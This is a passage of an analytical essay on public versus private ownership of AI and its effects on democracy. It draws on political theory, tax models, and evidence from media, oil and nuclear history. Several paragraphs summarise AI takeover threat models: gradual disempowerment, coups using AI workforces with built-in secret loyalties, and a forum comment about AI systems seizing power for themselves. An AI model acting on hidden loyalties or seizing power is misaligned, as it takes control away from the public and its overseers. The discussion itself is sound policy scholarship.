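The republican argument, which is unrelated to the American party, comes from a theory of freedom that Philip Pettit and Quentin Skinner revived. Hamilton (2025), in *Digital Domination*, illustrates the theory with a slave whose kind master never interferes with him. The slave can do as he likes only as long as his master allows it, so he is not free. Under Pettit's definition, one person dominates another to the extent that he can interfere, with impunity and at will, in choices the other could make.

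On this argument, it does not matter whether AI companies behave well. In *Beyond Participatory AI*, Maas and Moreno Inglés (2024) compare a developer that consults the public voluntarily to a benevolent dictator, though they grant that the case is less extreme. The developer decides whom to invite and which suggestions to use, and it can stop asking at any time. Common Wealth gives the example of Meta, which had declined or otherwise not acted on more than 40 per cent of its own oversight board's recommendations. By the republican standard, Meta would still dominate its users even if it had voluntarily accepted every recommendation.

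Hamilton argues that algorithms can restrict people without doing anything to them. For example, a man secretly shopping for an engagement ring uses a private browser window because he expects advertisements to follow him and spoil the surprise. In politics, a company's executives, or foreigners using its platform, can influence an election in a country whose voters cannot hold them to account.

The phrase "with impunity" weakens the argument as a case for changing who owns AI, because courts and regulators can take impunity away from a private owner. Maas and Moreno Inglés themselves propose a legal remedy for arbitrary power. They find the European Union's AI Act too vague because it tells developers to involve stakeholders "when relevant". They want the law to place an independent specialist in the design process, make developers disclose what participants said and how it was used, and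 let participants contest the result.

They turn to ownership because of a separate, Marxian premise that power comes from controlling productive assets. In AI, computing power is perhaps the most important of these. Their suggestions include platform cooperatives, which workers or users own, and James Muldoon's scheme for owning digital assets at the most local level possible, though they admit that nobody has a clear plan for achieving the latter. Cooperatives can run a delivery app, but it is hard to see how one would raise the tens of billions of dollars that a frontier developer needs. Common Wealth's partial answer is for governments to build public compute and give preferential access to democratically owned organisations.

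Regulation reduces domination only in the matters it covers. A company that must obey safety law may still be free to raise its prices, withdraw a model that hospitals rely on or change what its chatbot says about abortion. Hamilton doubts that national regulation can cover enough, because the companies operate across borders and innovate faster than governments make rules. A public owner would know more about a company's inner workings than a regulator would and might keep up with innovation more easily, but foreigners would have no more say over it than over a private company.

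### Himmelreich on the cost of participation

In "Against 'Democratizing AI'", the philosopher Johannes Himmelreich disputes the need for public participation. According to Maas and Moreno Inglés, he argues that participation takes time and money and may produce worse decisions, so it needs a strong justification. That justification could come from coercive power, pervasive effects on people's lives or involvement in a system of cooperation, but he argues that AI creates none of these by itself. Software that advises a judge is coercive only because courts already are, and its wider effects come from the society that uses it.

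Maas and Moreno Inglés answer that people cannot opt out of AI once hospitals, banks and courts depend on it, and that this is a kind of coercion. This stretches the word, since an electricity company would then be coercing everyone who needs electricity. Still, many countries have regulated or nationalised electricity for roughly that reason. Their answer about effects is better. Designers have to choose what counts as a fair decision, and two definitions of fairness can lead the same bank to refuse different people, even if society stays the same. When many banks build on the same frontier model, a few designers make some of those choices for all of them.

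The two sides disagree less than the title of Himmelreich's article suggests. He supports democratic governance of AI through deliberation and wants to repair existing democratic institutions. The other side wants only representatives, not everyone, to be involved in design. His objection is therefore a reason to be careful about consulting people on every product, but it does not count against a legislature regulating or even buying an AI company. A public owner could limit the burden of participation by leaving most decisions to managers who answer to parliament, but citizens would then have little say over particular products.

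### State ownership and its critics on the left

Republicans worry about arbitrary public power, which Pettit calls *imperium*, as much as arbitrary private power, which he calls *dominium*. If a minister could decide at will which groups may use the best models, citizens would be in the position of the slave with the kind master, even if they had elected the minister. Elections let them replace the minister every few years. Between elections, they need rules that bind the minister and courts that can overrule him, the same protections they need against a private owner.

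Some supporters of public ownership now say much the same. Common Wealth is cautious about state ownership of AI because governments have used new technology for surveillance and to strengthen the military-industrial complex. It prefers a mixture of democratic ownership models. *Don't Just Nationalize AI. Democratize It*, a July 2026 essay in the American socialist magazine Jacobin, responds to Senator Sanders's half-ownership plan. The essay argues that who holds the shares is crucial, but calls the assumption that state ownership will carry out the popular will close to "pure fantasy". It points out that Donald Trump has also argued for a large government stake.

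The essay endorses part of an argument by the economist Cecilia Rikap, who holds that ownership does not amount to control. Rikap also calls American nationalisation a "nationalist trap", because people all over the world supplied the models' data. Furendal points out that such nationalisation would leave most of the world without influence.

The *Jacobin* essay goes further than either of them in one respect, because it would not leave AI to elected officials. It proposes starting with the question of whom AI affects, and how deeply. This would give a large voice to workers whose jobs are at risk, whom the essay describes as quite possibly the largest stakeholders. These workers have a strong claim, but so do patients who could get a cheaper diagnosis, and the two groups may want opposite things. An elected legislature, despite its faults, is the usual place to settle such conflicts because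 every adult citizen has a vote. Anyone who wants a different body to direct a publicly owned AI company would have to say who appoints its members and how the public could remove them.

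## Models of bargaining power between owners, workers and the state

Lindblom thought that companies could punish a government by investing less, but he did not work out how severe the punishment would be or when it would come. Political scientists and economists have since built formal models of this problem, in which each side does the best it can given what it expects the others to do. Other models address why rulers who hold all the power ever share it. The usual answer is that rulers need something from the people they rule, and several writers fear that AI will end that need.

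### How far owners can limit a government

The theory of "structural dependence" holds that private investors limit what any government can do. *Social Democracy and the Class Struggle* (2025), an article in the socialist journal *Catalyst*, separates a weak version from a strong one. In the weak version, a government can't set wages and profits at any level it likes, because firms that never make a profit will close. Hardly anyone disputes this, and it leaves room for very different policies. In the strong version, a capitalist economy has one equilibrium split of income between wages and profits. If a government tries to raise the wage share above that level, owners cut investment, a downturn follows, voters grow angry and the government retreats.

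The political scientists Adam Przeworski and Michael Wallerstein examined this belief with several models. In one, which Przeworski describes in an introduction to part of Wallerstein's *Selected Works* (2008), a single union represents all workers and chooses what share of output goes to wages. Competing firms then decide how much of their profits to invest. Higher wages leave less profit to invest, so a union that takes more today will have a smaller economy to draw on later. A patient union therefore limits its wage demands, as long as workers cannot take over the firms and run them.

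Przeworski and Wallerstein (1988), in *Structural Dependence of the State on Capital*, asked what a government could do with taxes and transfers. Their model has wage earners, owners of capital who choose between investing and consuming their profits, and a government that may favour the wage earners. A tax on all profits reduces the return on an investment without reducing its cost, so owners invest less. A tax on only the profits that owners don't invest doesn't have this effect, because owners who invest pay no tax until they take the money out.

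A simplified case with one owner and two years shows why. Suppose the owner has one unit of profit. The tax rate on uninvested profits is *t*₀ this year and *t*₁ next year. If he invests the unit, it pays back *R* next year. If he takes it out now, he has 1 − *t*₀ after tax, which could earn interest at rate *r* elsewhere. He invests when

(1 − *t*₁) × *R* ≥ (1 − *t*₀) × (1 + *r*)

The owner invests only if he would keep at least as much as he could have by taking the money out now. If the tax rate is the same in both years, the two tax terms cancel, leaving *R* ≥ 1 + *r*, the same condition as with no tax. With interest at 5 per cent, an investment of 100 has to pay back at least 105, whether the tax rate is 20 or 80 per cent.

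Now suppose the tax rate is 20 per cent this year and the owner expects 50 per cent next year. The investment has to pay back 168, which few projects do, because he gives up 80 units after tax and will keep only half of what comes back. Once the 50 per cent rate is in force and he expects it to last, the required return falls back to 105.

Przeworski and Wallerstein reached the corresponding conclusions for the whole economy. In their model, private investment can continue under virtually any division of consumption between wage earners and owners once suitable taxes and transfers are in place. This contradicts the strong version of the claim that the state structurally depends on capital. But owners who expect a new policy can still invest less before it takes effect, even if the policy would not reduce investment once in force.

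This waiting period is a particular problem for democracies, because owners can see a tax coming while a party campaigns on it, wins an election and spends a year passing the law. Some owners will postpone their investments rather than cancel them, since the deduction is worth more once the higher rate applies, but a postponement just before an election can still make the government lose its majority. The government could backdate the tax to the day of the announcement, or let companies deduct investments at the future rate during the wait. In the two-year case, the second measure would exactly restore the original condition. Neither measure would help if owners expected another rise later.

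Howitt and Sinn (1989), in *Gradual Reforms of Capital Income Taxation*, found the same pattern for a closely related tax, on a firm's revenue minus its wages and investment. At a constant rate, the tax authority acts as a "fair, dormant partner", since it pays part of the cost of each investment and takes the same part of the return. This is very close to holding a non-voting share. A government can therefore acquire something like income rights in AI companies by taxing them, without owning any of them. The tax doesn't give it control rights, and won't make a company build the tenants' tool instead of the landlords'. It may also raise little for some years, because a company that invests everything it earns owes nothing, and the largest owners of compute are investing heavily.

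### Borders, share transfers and owners' savings

Owners could also send their money abroad. Wallerstein and Przeworski (1995) concluded in *Capital Taxation with Open Borders* that this constrains a government more only when investors expect taxes to rise. Under a stable tax on uninvested profits, a project worth building without the tax is still worth building with it. This is less reassuring when an owner plans to build only one very profitable data centre and could put it in either of two countries. It may be worth building in both, but the owner will prefer the country that leaves him more of the profit.

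A plan for the state to take shares in AI companies can also leave those companies with less money to invest, even before the plan becomes law. If a legislature debated taking half of every company's shares without payment, owners would expect to lose half of all future dividends, much as they would under a new 50 per cent dividend tax. In Howitt and Sinn's model, an expected rise in a dividend tax does not deter a company from investing its retained profits, because that money will bear the tax whenever it is paid out. But the model rules out share buybacks, which are now routine at American companies, and dividends larger than profits. Owners could use either to take money out before the tax rose. A dividend tax also makes people less willing to buy new shares, which developers such as Anthropic sell to raise capital. Paying owners the full market price would remove most of the deterrent,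 but the public would then have to buy the expected profits.

Economists disagree about whether expected taxes always make owners save less. *Chamley-Judd Revisited* (2018) examines a model in which the government wants to redistribute from capitalists to workers. If capitalists are reluctant enough to shift consumption between years, the best tax for this purpose rises over time because of how their saving responds to the taxes they expect. Owners who expect taxes to leave them poorer may save more. Founders who already have more money than they can spend may respond differently, particularly if they build AI for reasons other than profit.

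### Why rulers give people the vote

Przeworski and Wallerstein wrote about countries where workers could already vote. *A Theory of Political Transitions* (Acemoglu and Robinson, 2001) asks why a rich elite would give the vote to people who will use it to tax the rich. In the model, the poor majority has no formal power but can threaten revolution. The threat is strongest when people have less to lose, such as during recessions.

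The elite can try to prevent a revolution by redistributing some income, but the poor know that the payments may stop when the danger passes. Suppose a revolution would be worth five units a year to the poor, and crises come one year in ten. If the elite pays ten units in a crisis year and nothing otherwise, the poor get an average of one unit a year, so they would do better by revolting. If having the vote secured them six units every year, they would prefer it to revolution. Extending the vote commits the elite to redistribution because the poor can still set taxes after the crisis. Acemoglu and Robinson (2006) write that political institutions regulate who will have power in future as well as who benefits today.

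The elite can also try to take the vote back. Democracy redistributes income away from them, which gives them a reason to support a coup, especially where they have more to lose. Acemoglu and Robinson conclude that very unequal countries are less likely to keep democracy and may swing between regimes.

A weakness of the model is that it assumes the poor can act as a single group. Each person would share in the gains of a successful revolution whether or not they took part, so everyone has a reason to avoid the danger of joining. In *Political Economy Lectures 8 and 9*, Acemoglu (2026) still teaches the framework but promises his students "more credible alternative theories" by the end.

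A broader version of the argument depends less on revolution. Rulers need people to pay taxes, serve in armies and staff offices, and people can ask for rights in return. English kings summoned parliaments largely because they wanted consent to new taxes. On this account, citizens have influence because they can withhold something rulers cannot easily get elsewhere.

### If AI replaces the people whom rulers need

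Drago and Laine (2025), in *The Intelligence Curse*, apply this reasoning to an economy in which AI does nearly all the work. They expect that states and companies would no longer need ordinary people in the economy, and so would lose their reason to educate them and keep them content. The name comes from the "resource curse", the tendency of some governments that live on oil revenue to neglect citizens whose taxes they do not need. Drago and Laine want developers to favour AI that makes workers more productive over AI that replaces them, and they want control of AI to be spread widely.

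Drago and Laine's argument explains a ruler's incentives better than it explains what a functioning democracy would do. Pensioners in rich democracies do little paid work and would have little power in a strike, yet governments protect their incomes because they vote. Defenders of the argument could answer that pensioners live among workers, soldiers and officials who would resist if a government cancelled elections. Votes may be enough to protect people while democratic institutions survive, but those institutions may survive partly because governments need people's work.

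*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit et al., 2025) describes how a public could lose influence without anyone seizing it. Companies replace employees because AI is cheaper, governments replace officials for the same reason, and each replacement removes somebody who might have objected to a decision. This requires neither a single breakthrough nor hostile AI. Owners who keep people in charge may lose to competitors who don't, so even the legal owners could end up with little real control. Nationalisation would change who receives the profits but leave this competitive pressure in place, at least where the state's laboratory competes with foreign ones.

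*Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) objects that accounts like this one assume uninterrupted technological progress. A long pause would give legislatures time to respond. But even if progress stopped, governments could come to depend less on workers if existing systems were already good enough to replace many of them and companies kept adopting those systems. The objection therefore casts more doubt on the scale and timing of the process than on its direction.

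*AI-Enabled Coups* (Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar, 2025) considers deliberate seizures of power. Even dictators have needed soldiers willing to shoot and civil servants willing to carry out orders, and these people have sometimes refused. AI systems that surpass the best human experts at weapons design, planning and hacking could make them unnecessary. The paper identifies three dangers. An institution's leaders could make its AI workforce loyal to them alone, someone could build a secret loyalty into a system that others later rely on, or a few people could keep the most dangerous capabilities to themselves.

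The people most likely to plot a coup include leaders of AI companies, heads of state and military officials, so neither public nor private ownership removes the risk. A government that merged the private developers into one public laboratory could stop an executive from staging a coup, but it would leave no rival developer with systems capable of resisting the people who control the laboratory. Several private companies provide that check on one another, though each may still be controlled by one or two people.

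In a discussion of *AI-enabled coups* on the forum LessWrong, a commenter argued that human plotters would also make it easier for AI systems to seize power for themselves, because the plotters would have to trust the systems with the coup and could not easily have other people oversee them. If so, even a selfish plotter has a reason to hesitate, though this risk might not deter someone who believed a rival was about to attempt a coup.

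### An illustration with 120 units of revenue

An invented example shows how the form of ownership changes these threats. A state collects 120 units of revenue a year, 100 from taxes on wages and 20 from AI. Some years later it still collects 120, but 30 come from wages and 90 from AI. A general strike that stopped all wage taxes would have cost the state 83 per cent of its revenue before the change, and would cost 25 per cent after it. The AI revenue at risk has risen from 17 to 75 per cent of the total.

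| Who owns the AI after the change | Revenue that one private owner could withhold | Who is in a position to threaten the public |
|---|---|---|
| One firm | 75 per cent | The firm, or the firm and the government together |
| Nine firms of equal size | About 8 per cent each | Firms that act together, or a supplier they share |
| The state | None | Whoever commands the state |
| A fund that pays citizens by right | None | A government able to change or ignore the fund's rules |

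A single firm could not carry out its threat all at once, because its data centres are already built and switching them off would end its own income too. A more believable threat is to stop replacing them. If a fifth of the chips wear out each year, the state would lose 18 units in the first year, or 15 per cent of its revenue, which is large enough to worry the government. The government can also threaten the firm with fines, price controls or seizure, and these threats are stronger if another company could take over the service.

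With nine firms, the state can do without any one of them, and each firm has to consider that the other eight will take its customers if it leaves. Friedman expected competition to provide this protection, but it fails if all nine rent from the same cloud company or lobby together.

If the state owns the AI, no private owner can hold back the 90 units. This removes the threat that Lindblom described and leaves an elected government freer to do what voters want. Public ownership also makes the threat that Hayek described more serious, because a government that can pay the police out of AI revenue during a general strike is freer to ignore voters. The engineers who run the systems might refuse to work, but the rest of the public would have to rely on elections and courts.

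Under the fund, the 90 units would go to citizens as equal payments, and the government would have to tax citizens to get any of the money. It would again need a legislature to approve most of its budget, much as English kings did. Citizens would also have an income that did not depend on an employer or an official, and could spend some of it on opposition newspapers and campaigns. Public funds in Alaska and Norway follow parts of this model.

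But citizens who receive a dividend have nothing to withhold when they are angry with the government. They cannot shut down the fund's data centres the way workers can stop work. If a ruler cancelled the payments, citizens would need courts to order their return and officials to obey the courts. The fund gives people a legal claim that may be hard to repeal, as the vote does in Acemoglu and Robinson's model, but it doesn't replace the power that made the elite grant the vote.

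The example holds total revenue constant, which favours the pessimists. If wage taxes had stayed at 100 while AI revenue rose from 20 to 90, the workers' share would have fallen from 83 to 53 per cent, but the state would lose as much revenue in a strike as before. The workers' bargaining power depends on whether the state could manage without the wage taxes. A state with 1,000 units of AI revenue probably could, even if wages had never fallen.

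### What the models assume

Each of these models treats a large group as one person. In the tax models, owners all want more consumption, although in practice Amazon would gain from some rules that hurt Anthropic. Workers are likewise given equal power to strike, although a few hundred chip engineers could do more damage than a million shop assistants. Who can threaten whom may depend on these differences within each group as much as on the form of ownership.

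The models also take people's political opinions as given. In the 1988 model, owners affect a government only by investing or not investing, so it leaves out any influence they might have by owning AI systems that hundreds of millions of voters ask about politics. The government in the model wants only a particular division of income, so the result does not cover safety rules, military uses or most of the other things that citizens might want to control.

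Przeworski and Wallerstein could refute the strong version of structural dependence with a formal model because one consistent counterexample is enough to disprove a general claim. Such a model can't establish how often owners carry out their threats, or how much revenue a state must get from sources other than its citizens before it stops responding to them. The writers on AI go further beyond the evidence, since no state yet raises most of its revenue from AI. The closest cases are governments funded by oil or state companies, whose records economists can compare with those of governments funded by taxes.

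## Cross-country statistics on ownership and democracy

Many governments have owned oil companies, newspapers, television stations or a large part of industry. Researchers comparing countries have found that democracy usually does worse where the state owns more. The reason is much harder to establish, because governments choose what to own.

A ruler who already controls the courts and the police can easily take over a newspaper. In that case autocracy has led to state ownership, the reverse of what a critic of state ownership wants to prove. A third factor may also cause both. Weak courts, for instance, make it easier to seize a company and to rig an election. Comparing countries with similar incomes, or following the same countries over many years, reduces these problems but doesn't remove them.

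The studies also measure how democratic a whole country is, not whether its citizens control the oil company or the television station. They therefore help to show whether state ownership endangers democracy, but provide little evidence on whether it gives voters control of an industry.

### Economic freedom and political freedom

Lawson and Clark (2010), in *Examining the Hayek-Friedman hypothesis on economic and political freedom*, tested the claim that a society needs high economic freedom to have high political freedom. Using ratings of both for up to 123 countries, going as far back as 1970, they looked for countries with relatively high political freedom but without relatively high economic freedom. They found few such countries, and the number fell over time. They judged that the hypothesis holds up fairly well.

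India is a counterexample to the strict claim. It nationalised its largest banks in 1969 and used licences to control what many private factories could make, yet it held competitive elections throughout, apart from the emergency of 1975 to 1977. India's case doesn't rule out the weaker claim that extensive state control of the economy and competitive elections are an unusual combination.

The ratings of economic freedom cover much more than ownership. The Fraser Institute's index, which Lawson co-authors, averages five areas: the size of government, the legal system and property rights, sound money, freedom to trade across borders, and regulation. State ownership is rated within the first area, and a country's rating falls as state companies supply more of its output and as the government's share of investment grows. When Lawson and Clark wrote, this was one of four equally weighted ratings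 in that area, so a country that dropped from 10 to 0 on it, with everything else unchanged, would have lost only half a point out of ten on the whole index.

Courts, inflation and trade count for far more in the economic freedom index than state ownership does, which is why the Nordic countries score well despite high taxes and many state companies. A government could nationalise every AI developer in its country and hardly change its score. Countries also score higher in the legal area for having independent courts, which most people would regard as part of a free political system, so economic and political freedom overlap somewhat by definition.

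Political freedom may also produce economic freedom. *Regime Stability and Economic Freedom* gives several reasons to expect this. Democracies protect private property along with other rights, competition for votes pushes rulers towards reforms that leave people better off, and checks and balances make it harder for businesses to obtain privileges from officials. Both freedoms also spread in the same decades. The world average on a ten-point democracy index rose from 3 in 1980 to 5.73 in 2010. If both freedoms rise everywhere, exceptions to the pattern become rarer whether or not one causes the other. In Eastern Europe, one common cause was the European Union's requirement that applicants have both a stable democracy and a working market economy. Eight formerly communist countries joined on those terms in 2004.

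*How Are Institutions Related?* (2010), a chapter of the Fraser index's annual report, looks at changes over time instead. It tests whether reforms tend to last and whether pairs of institutions are "cointegrated", meaning that a change in one becomes permanent only if the other changes too. It finds that changes in most formal economic and political institutions do last. Cointegration would be better evidence of a link than a single-year comparison, but it would not show which institution leads, and a third could be causing both to change.

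In *Political and Economic Freedom, and the Social Orders*, Kapás and Czeglédi argue on theoretical grounds for a narrower hypothesis, that economic freedom is necessary for keeping political freedom, but only in "open access orders", roughly societies in which anyone can set up a company or a party under the same rules. This version suits the question about AI better, since most frontier developers are in a country that is already democratic. But it concerns economic freedom as a whole, not the ownership of one industry.

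### Who owns the news

Djankov, McLiesh and colleagues (2003) tested ownership directly in *Who Owns the Media?*. They recorded who owned the five largest daily newspapers and the five largest television stations in 97 countries at the end of 1999. They traced each chain of shareholders to whoever held the most votes, requiring at least 20 per cent at every link. On average the state owned about 29 per cent of the newspapers and 60 per cent of the television stations. Families owned most of the rest, so in practice the alternative to a state press was usually a few rich families. Only 4 per cent of the media companies had dispersed ownership, with no dominant shareholder.

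Djankov and colleagues tested whether states own media to give the public fuller and less biased news than rich owners would, or to keep the government in office. They found more state ownership in more autocratic countries. They then compared countries while holding constant income, schooling, autocracy and state ownership in the rest of the economy. On a scale from 0 to 1, a country whose leading newspapers all belonged to the state scored about 0.18 lower on political rights and about 0.15 lower on civil liberties than a country where none did. For television the gaps were 0.12 and 0.07, and neither was statistically significant at the 5 per cent level. For radio the gaps were negligible.

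One explanation Djankov and colleagues offer is that a private press keeps state broadcasters honest. Outcomes were worse where the state owned both the press and television. But the civil liberties score includes freedom of expression, so part of that gap may only show that a state-owned press is less free. They also warn that their data cover only one point in time, and that some unmeasured feature of a country could explain both its media ownership and its politics.

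The Nordic countries show that the kind of state ownership matters. State broadcasters had 80 per cent of the top five stations' audience in Denmark, 51 per cent in Sweden, 48 per cent in Finland and 47 per cent in Norway. These were among the freest countries in the world, and the state owned none of their leading newspapers. The dataset puts their broadcasters in the same category as both the BBC, whose charter has safeguards against interference by ministers, and Myanmar's main television station, which the Ministry of Information ran directly. An average across such different institutions cannot show how an independent public broadcaster affects democracy.

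The "private" category is just as mixed, because it includes both independent outlets and outlets under government influence. Singapore's five leading dailies count as family-owned, although the government had to approve the holders of special shares with 200 votes each. Peru had no state-owned outlets among its leading newspapers and stations, yet it is listed among the countries that jailed journalists. Its intelligence chief, Vladimiro Montesinos, was at that time paying the owners of the main television channels for favourable coverage. In September 2000, a small private cable channel that he was not paying broadcast a video of him bribing a congressman, and the government collapsed within weeks.

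Djankov and colleagues report figures from election monitors in Ukraine, who measured bias at each station, and these are perhaps more informative than the regressions. The state channel gave 51 per cent of its election coverage to the incumbent president, and three-quarters of that was favourable. Inter, a private channel whose owners included the deputy speaker of parliament, covered him much as the state channel did, giving him 48.5 per cent of its coverage, of which 73 per cent was favourable. STB, another private channel, gave him 23 per cent, of which 40 per cent was favourable.

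The 97-country data do not measure how well a public broadcaster's rules protect it from ministers, which is what designers of a public AI developer would most like to know. Individual countries provide some evidence. In 2014, Germany's constitutional court limited politicians and officials to a third of the seats on the supervisory bodies of the public broadcaster ZDF. Poland's weaker safeguards let election winners use their legal powers to choose who ran public television. In 2016, a new parliamentary majority let the treasury minister appoint the broadcaster's heads, and the broadcaster then favoured the governing party. After that party lost power in 2023, the next government used the state's rights as sole shareholder to dismiss the management. Defenders said this restored balance, and critics said it bypassed the law.

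### Oil before and after nationalisation

The political "resource curse" is the hypothesis that oil wealth makes dictatorships less likely to become democracies, partly because rulers can use the money to buy support. Stephen Haber and Victor Menaldo challenged it in 2011 with data from 1800 to 2006. Their main model covered 163 countries and controlled for lasting differences between them, such as geography. They found no curse, and some of their results suggested that oil helped democracy.

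Andersen and Ross (2014), in *The Big Oil Change*, reanalysed the same data and pointed out that countries produced almost no oil for most of those two centuries. No country produced $100 worth per person before 1918, and only four did in 1949. Until the late 1960s, a few Western companies also kept most of the profits from oilfields in poorer countries. Governments then revised the contracts or nationalised the fields, most often between 1973 and 1976. Andersen and Ross cite an estimate that the governments' share of oil profits rose from 50 per cent in the early 1960s to 98 per cent by 1974.

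If oil harms democracy only when the state gets the money, the harm should appear after the 1970s, and it does. The table shows the percentage chance that a country becomes democratic in any one year. Oil income is per person, in 2007 dollars.

| Period | Under $100 of oil income | Over $100 | Over $500 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1940–1980 | 1.67 | 1.74 | 1.90 |
| 1981–2002 | 3.70 | 1.56 | 0.74 |

A country with a 3.70 per cent chance of becoming democratic each year has a 56 per cent chance of doing so within 22 years, compared with 15 per cent for a country whose annual chance is 0.74 per cent.

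Andersen and Ross then added a change of date to Haber and Menaldo's own model. In simplified form,

yearly change in democracy = *a* × oil + *b* × oil × *P* + other factors

where *P* is 0 up to 1980 and 1 afterwards. Oil's effect is therefore *a* in the early period and *a* + *b* in the later one. With oil income in thousands of dollars per person and democracy on a scale from 0 to 100, *a* comes to about 0.05 and *b* to about −0.15, which makes the later effect −0.10. The fall is statistically clear, but an effect of −0.10 is not reliably different from zero. With the break at 1984, the later effect is −0.29, and that is reliable.

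The estimated harm depends heavily on the date chosen for the break. In a version that allows oil five years to affect democracy, an extra $2,618 per person lowers the democracy score by one point if the break falls in 1980 and by 4.7 points if it falls in 1984. Even with the later date, oil accounts for only about 3 per cent of the variation in democracy among oil-producing countries.

Haber and Menaldo had also examined 53 countries that relied on oil or minerals, and found signs of a resource curse in only eight. Many had become more democratic despite their resources. Andersen and Ross replied that countries without oil had become much more democratic over the same years. The gains in resource-reliant countries therefore don't rule out a curse, since those countries might have become even more democratic without their resources.

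This is good evidence that something changed around 1980, but weaker evidence that nationalisation was responsible. Andersen and Ross used the same break year for every country, regardless of what it had nationalised or when, and they say they cannot prove the cause without better data. Oil prices also soared in the 1970s. In the later period, communist governments fell in Eastern Europe, where most countries had little oil. However, the model allows for the spread of democracy within regions, which should account for some of this effect.

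Mahdavi (2020), in *NOCs, Oil Revenues, and Leadership Survival*, comes closer to testing ownership itself, using a cross-country dataset of national oil companies (NOCs). He finds that nationalisation increases the state's share of oil revenue and makes both leaders and regimes more likely to survive. But leaders decide when to nationalise, and their expectations of staying in office may affect the decision. Nationalisations are also rare, and Mahdavi (2014) counts only 45 since the 1930s. Reviewers in a *Book Review Roundtable* on the book that contains the 2020 analysis asked for fuller attention to other explanations and more care about which minerals the argument covers.

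Pauline Jones Luong and Erika Weinthal (2010) compared five former Soviet republics that began with similar institutions and then chose different owners for their oil and gas. Turkmenistan and Uzbekistan kept state ownership and control, Azerbaijan kept ownership but shared control with foreign companies, Kazakhstan sold to foreigners, and Russia sold to its own businessmen. They argue that oil wealth does harm only where the state dominates the industry. In Russia, private owners and the government each had reasons to want predictable taxes, and they negotiated a better tax code.

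Their main outcome, however, is how a government taxes and spends, and a dictatorship can have a good tax code. Kazakhstan remained authoritarian while foreign companies worked in its oilfields. In Russia, police arrested Mikhail Khodorkovsky, the head of the oil company Yukos and a funder of opposition parties, in October 2003. Fourteen months later, Yukos's main production unit belonged to Rosneft, a state company. Friedman would have seen the danger in the opposition losing such a patron. But the government became more authoritarian before it took the oil, and a statistical table would show only that state ownership and autocracy occurred together.

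### State companies under elected governments

The oil studies find harm mostly in countries that were already dictatorships. Caselli and Tesei (2011), in *Resource Windfalls, Political Regimes, and Political Stability*, found that autocracies became more autocratic after windfalls from natural resources, but that windfalls had no effect on the political system in democracies. Andersen and Ross note that other studies also find no average effect of oil on democracies.

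Norway had been a democracy for generations before it found oil in the late 1960s. The state still owns 67 per cent of Equinor, the country's largest oil company, and saves much of the oil revenue in a public fund. Norway shows that democracy can survive state ownership of a country's main source of wealth, but not that it would do so without courts, newspapers and civil servants like Norway's. The Nordic countries have all of these, and there are too few such countries for any statistical method to tell which one protected democracy.

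Elected governments can misuse state companies without becoming dictatorships. When the OECD surveyed 347 directors and executives of state-owned companies in 34 countries for a 2018 report on integrity, 42 per cent said that corruption or other irregular practices had occurred in their company in the previous three years. That figure is high, but it does not show whether private companies in the same industries would do better. It supports the OECD's usual advice to keep ministers out of daily management and to appoint boards on merit.

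In UC Santa Barbara's *Rigged States*, Mahdavi says that a national oil company's first objective is to serve its leaders' political strategy, ahead of profit. For an autocrat, this means giving money to supporters. In a democracy, it could mean giving jobs to party members or doing what voters asked for. The OECD's advice would make both less likely.

### How far oil and media resemble AI

AI resembles oil in that a few companies with few employees could earn very large sums. But a seized oilfield goes on producing for decades, while a government that seized an AI developer would get a model that competitors might overtake within a year, chips that wear out, and contracts with engineers who could resign. Seizure would therefore bring less lasting revenue than it did for the oil states, unless the government also kept the staff and suppliers content.

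Oil and AI also differ, for now, in the amounts of money involved. Andersen and Ross count a country as a significant producer once its oil income passes $100 per person. For the United States that would be about $34 billion a year in 2007 prices, or around 1 per cent of what the federal government collects today. If the government owned American AI companies, they could earn far more than that and it would still need its taxpayers. A small country with a large public stake in AI could do without them sooner.

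Caselli and Tesei's result is reassuring about public ownership in established democracies, but the democracies in their data still needed their citizens as workers, soldiers and taxpayers when the windfall arrived. If AI ended that need, as Drago and Laine fear, the past behaviour of democracies with oil would be a poor guide.

Media is a closer comparison in one respect, because people ask chatbots about politics. The results for newspapers are a reason not to let the state own every leading model. The results for television suggest that a public option (a publicly run AI service beside private ones) carries much less risk where private competitors and a free press can expose its bias. But bias is harder to monitor in a chatbot than on television. The monitors in Ukraine could time the television coverage, whereas a chatbot gives each user a separate answer in private, and its owner can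 change the model overnight.

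## Historical comparison: nuclear energy and electricity in the United States

In a comparison of countries as different as Norway and Turkmenistan, it is hard to separate the effect of ownership from the effects of other differences. The United States has tried several forms of ownership for nuclear energy and for electricity under one constitution, with the same courts and much the same press. This makes it easier to see what changed with ownership, although two technologies in one country cannot establish a general rule.

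### Nuclear energy as a state monopoly

*A Short History of Nuclear Regulation, 1946–2009* (Walker and Wellock, 2010) describes the Atomic Energy Act of 1946 as creating a virtual government monopoly. The act allowed no private commercial use of atomic energy, and the government owned all fissionable material, meaning the uranium and plutonium that can sustain a chain reaction. The War Department had drafted a bill that would have kept atomic energy closely tied to the military, but Congress gave control to five civilians, the Atomic Energy Commission (AEC).

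Congress set up a Joint Committee on Atomic Energy, with nine senators and nine representatives, to supervise the AEC. Scholars have called it perhaps the most powerful committee in the history of Congress, according to the Congressional Research Service's *9/11 Commission Recommendations*. The AEC had to keep it "fully and currently informed", which in practice included decisions still under discussion. From 1954 the Defense Department had to do the same for its nuclear work. Senator Stuart Symington learned how many atomic weapons the country had and where it kept them only after he joined the Joint Committee in 1971, although he had sat on the Armed Services Committee for 18 years.

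The committee could also decide things. Every bill on atomic energy went to it, and both chambers usually passed what it wrote. If their versions differed, members of the same committee negotiated the compromise. From 1951 the AEC had to lay certain decisions before the committee and wait 30 days, beginning with plans to share secret data with other countries, so that Congress could block them. The committee seldom had to use this veto because the AEC usually gave way first. (The Supreme Court ruled vetoes of this kind unconstitutional in 1983, so Congress could not copy the arrangement exactly for AI.)

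Elected politicians therefore controlled a state-owned technology rather than only overseeing it, but that control belonged to just the 18 members of the committee. Other members of Congress lacked the information to challenge the committee, which settled many important questions in private negotiation with the executive. Voters in New Mexico could remove Senator Clinton Anderson, who led the committee for a time, but they could not know much of what he had done there.

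Some of the secrets, such as the size of the stockpile, would have helped an enemy, but others mainly protected officials from the public. In 1947 an AEC official ordered staff to keep secret any documents about experiments on humans that might harm public opinion or lead to lawsuits. In 1949 the AEC's scientific advisers recommended against developing the hydrogen bomb. President Truman announced in January 1950 that work on it would go ahead, and the advisers' report stayed secret until the 1970s. State ownership did not require this secrecy. The 1946 act restricted information about atomic energy whoever held it, so it would also have applied to privately owned laboratories.

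### Private reactors and a compromised regulator
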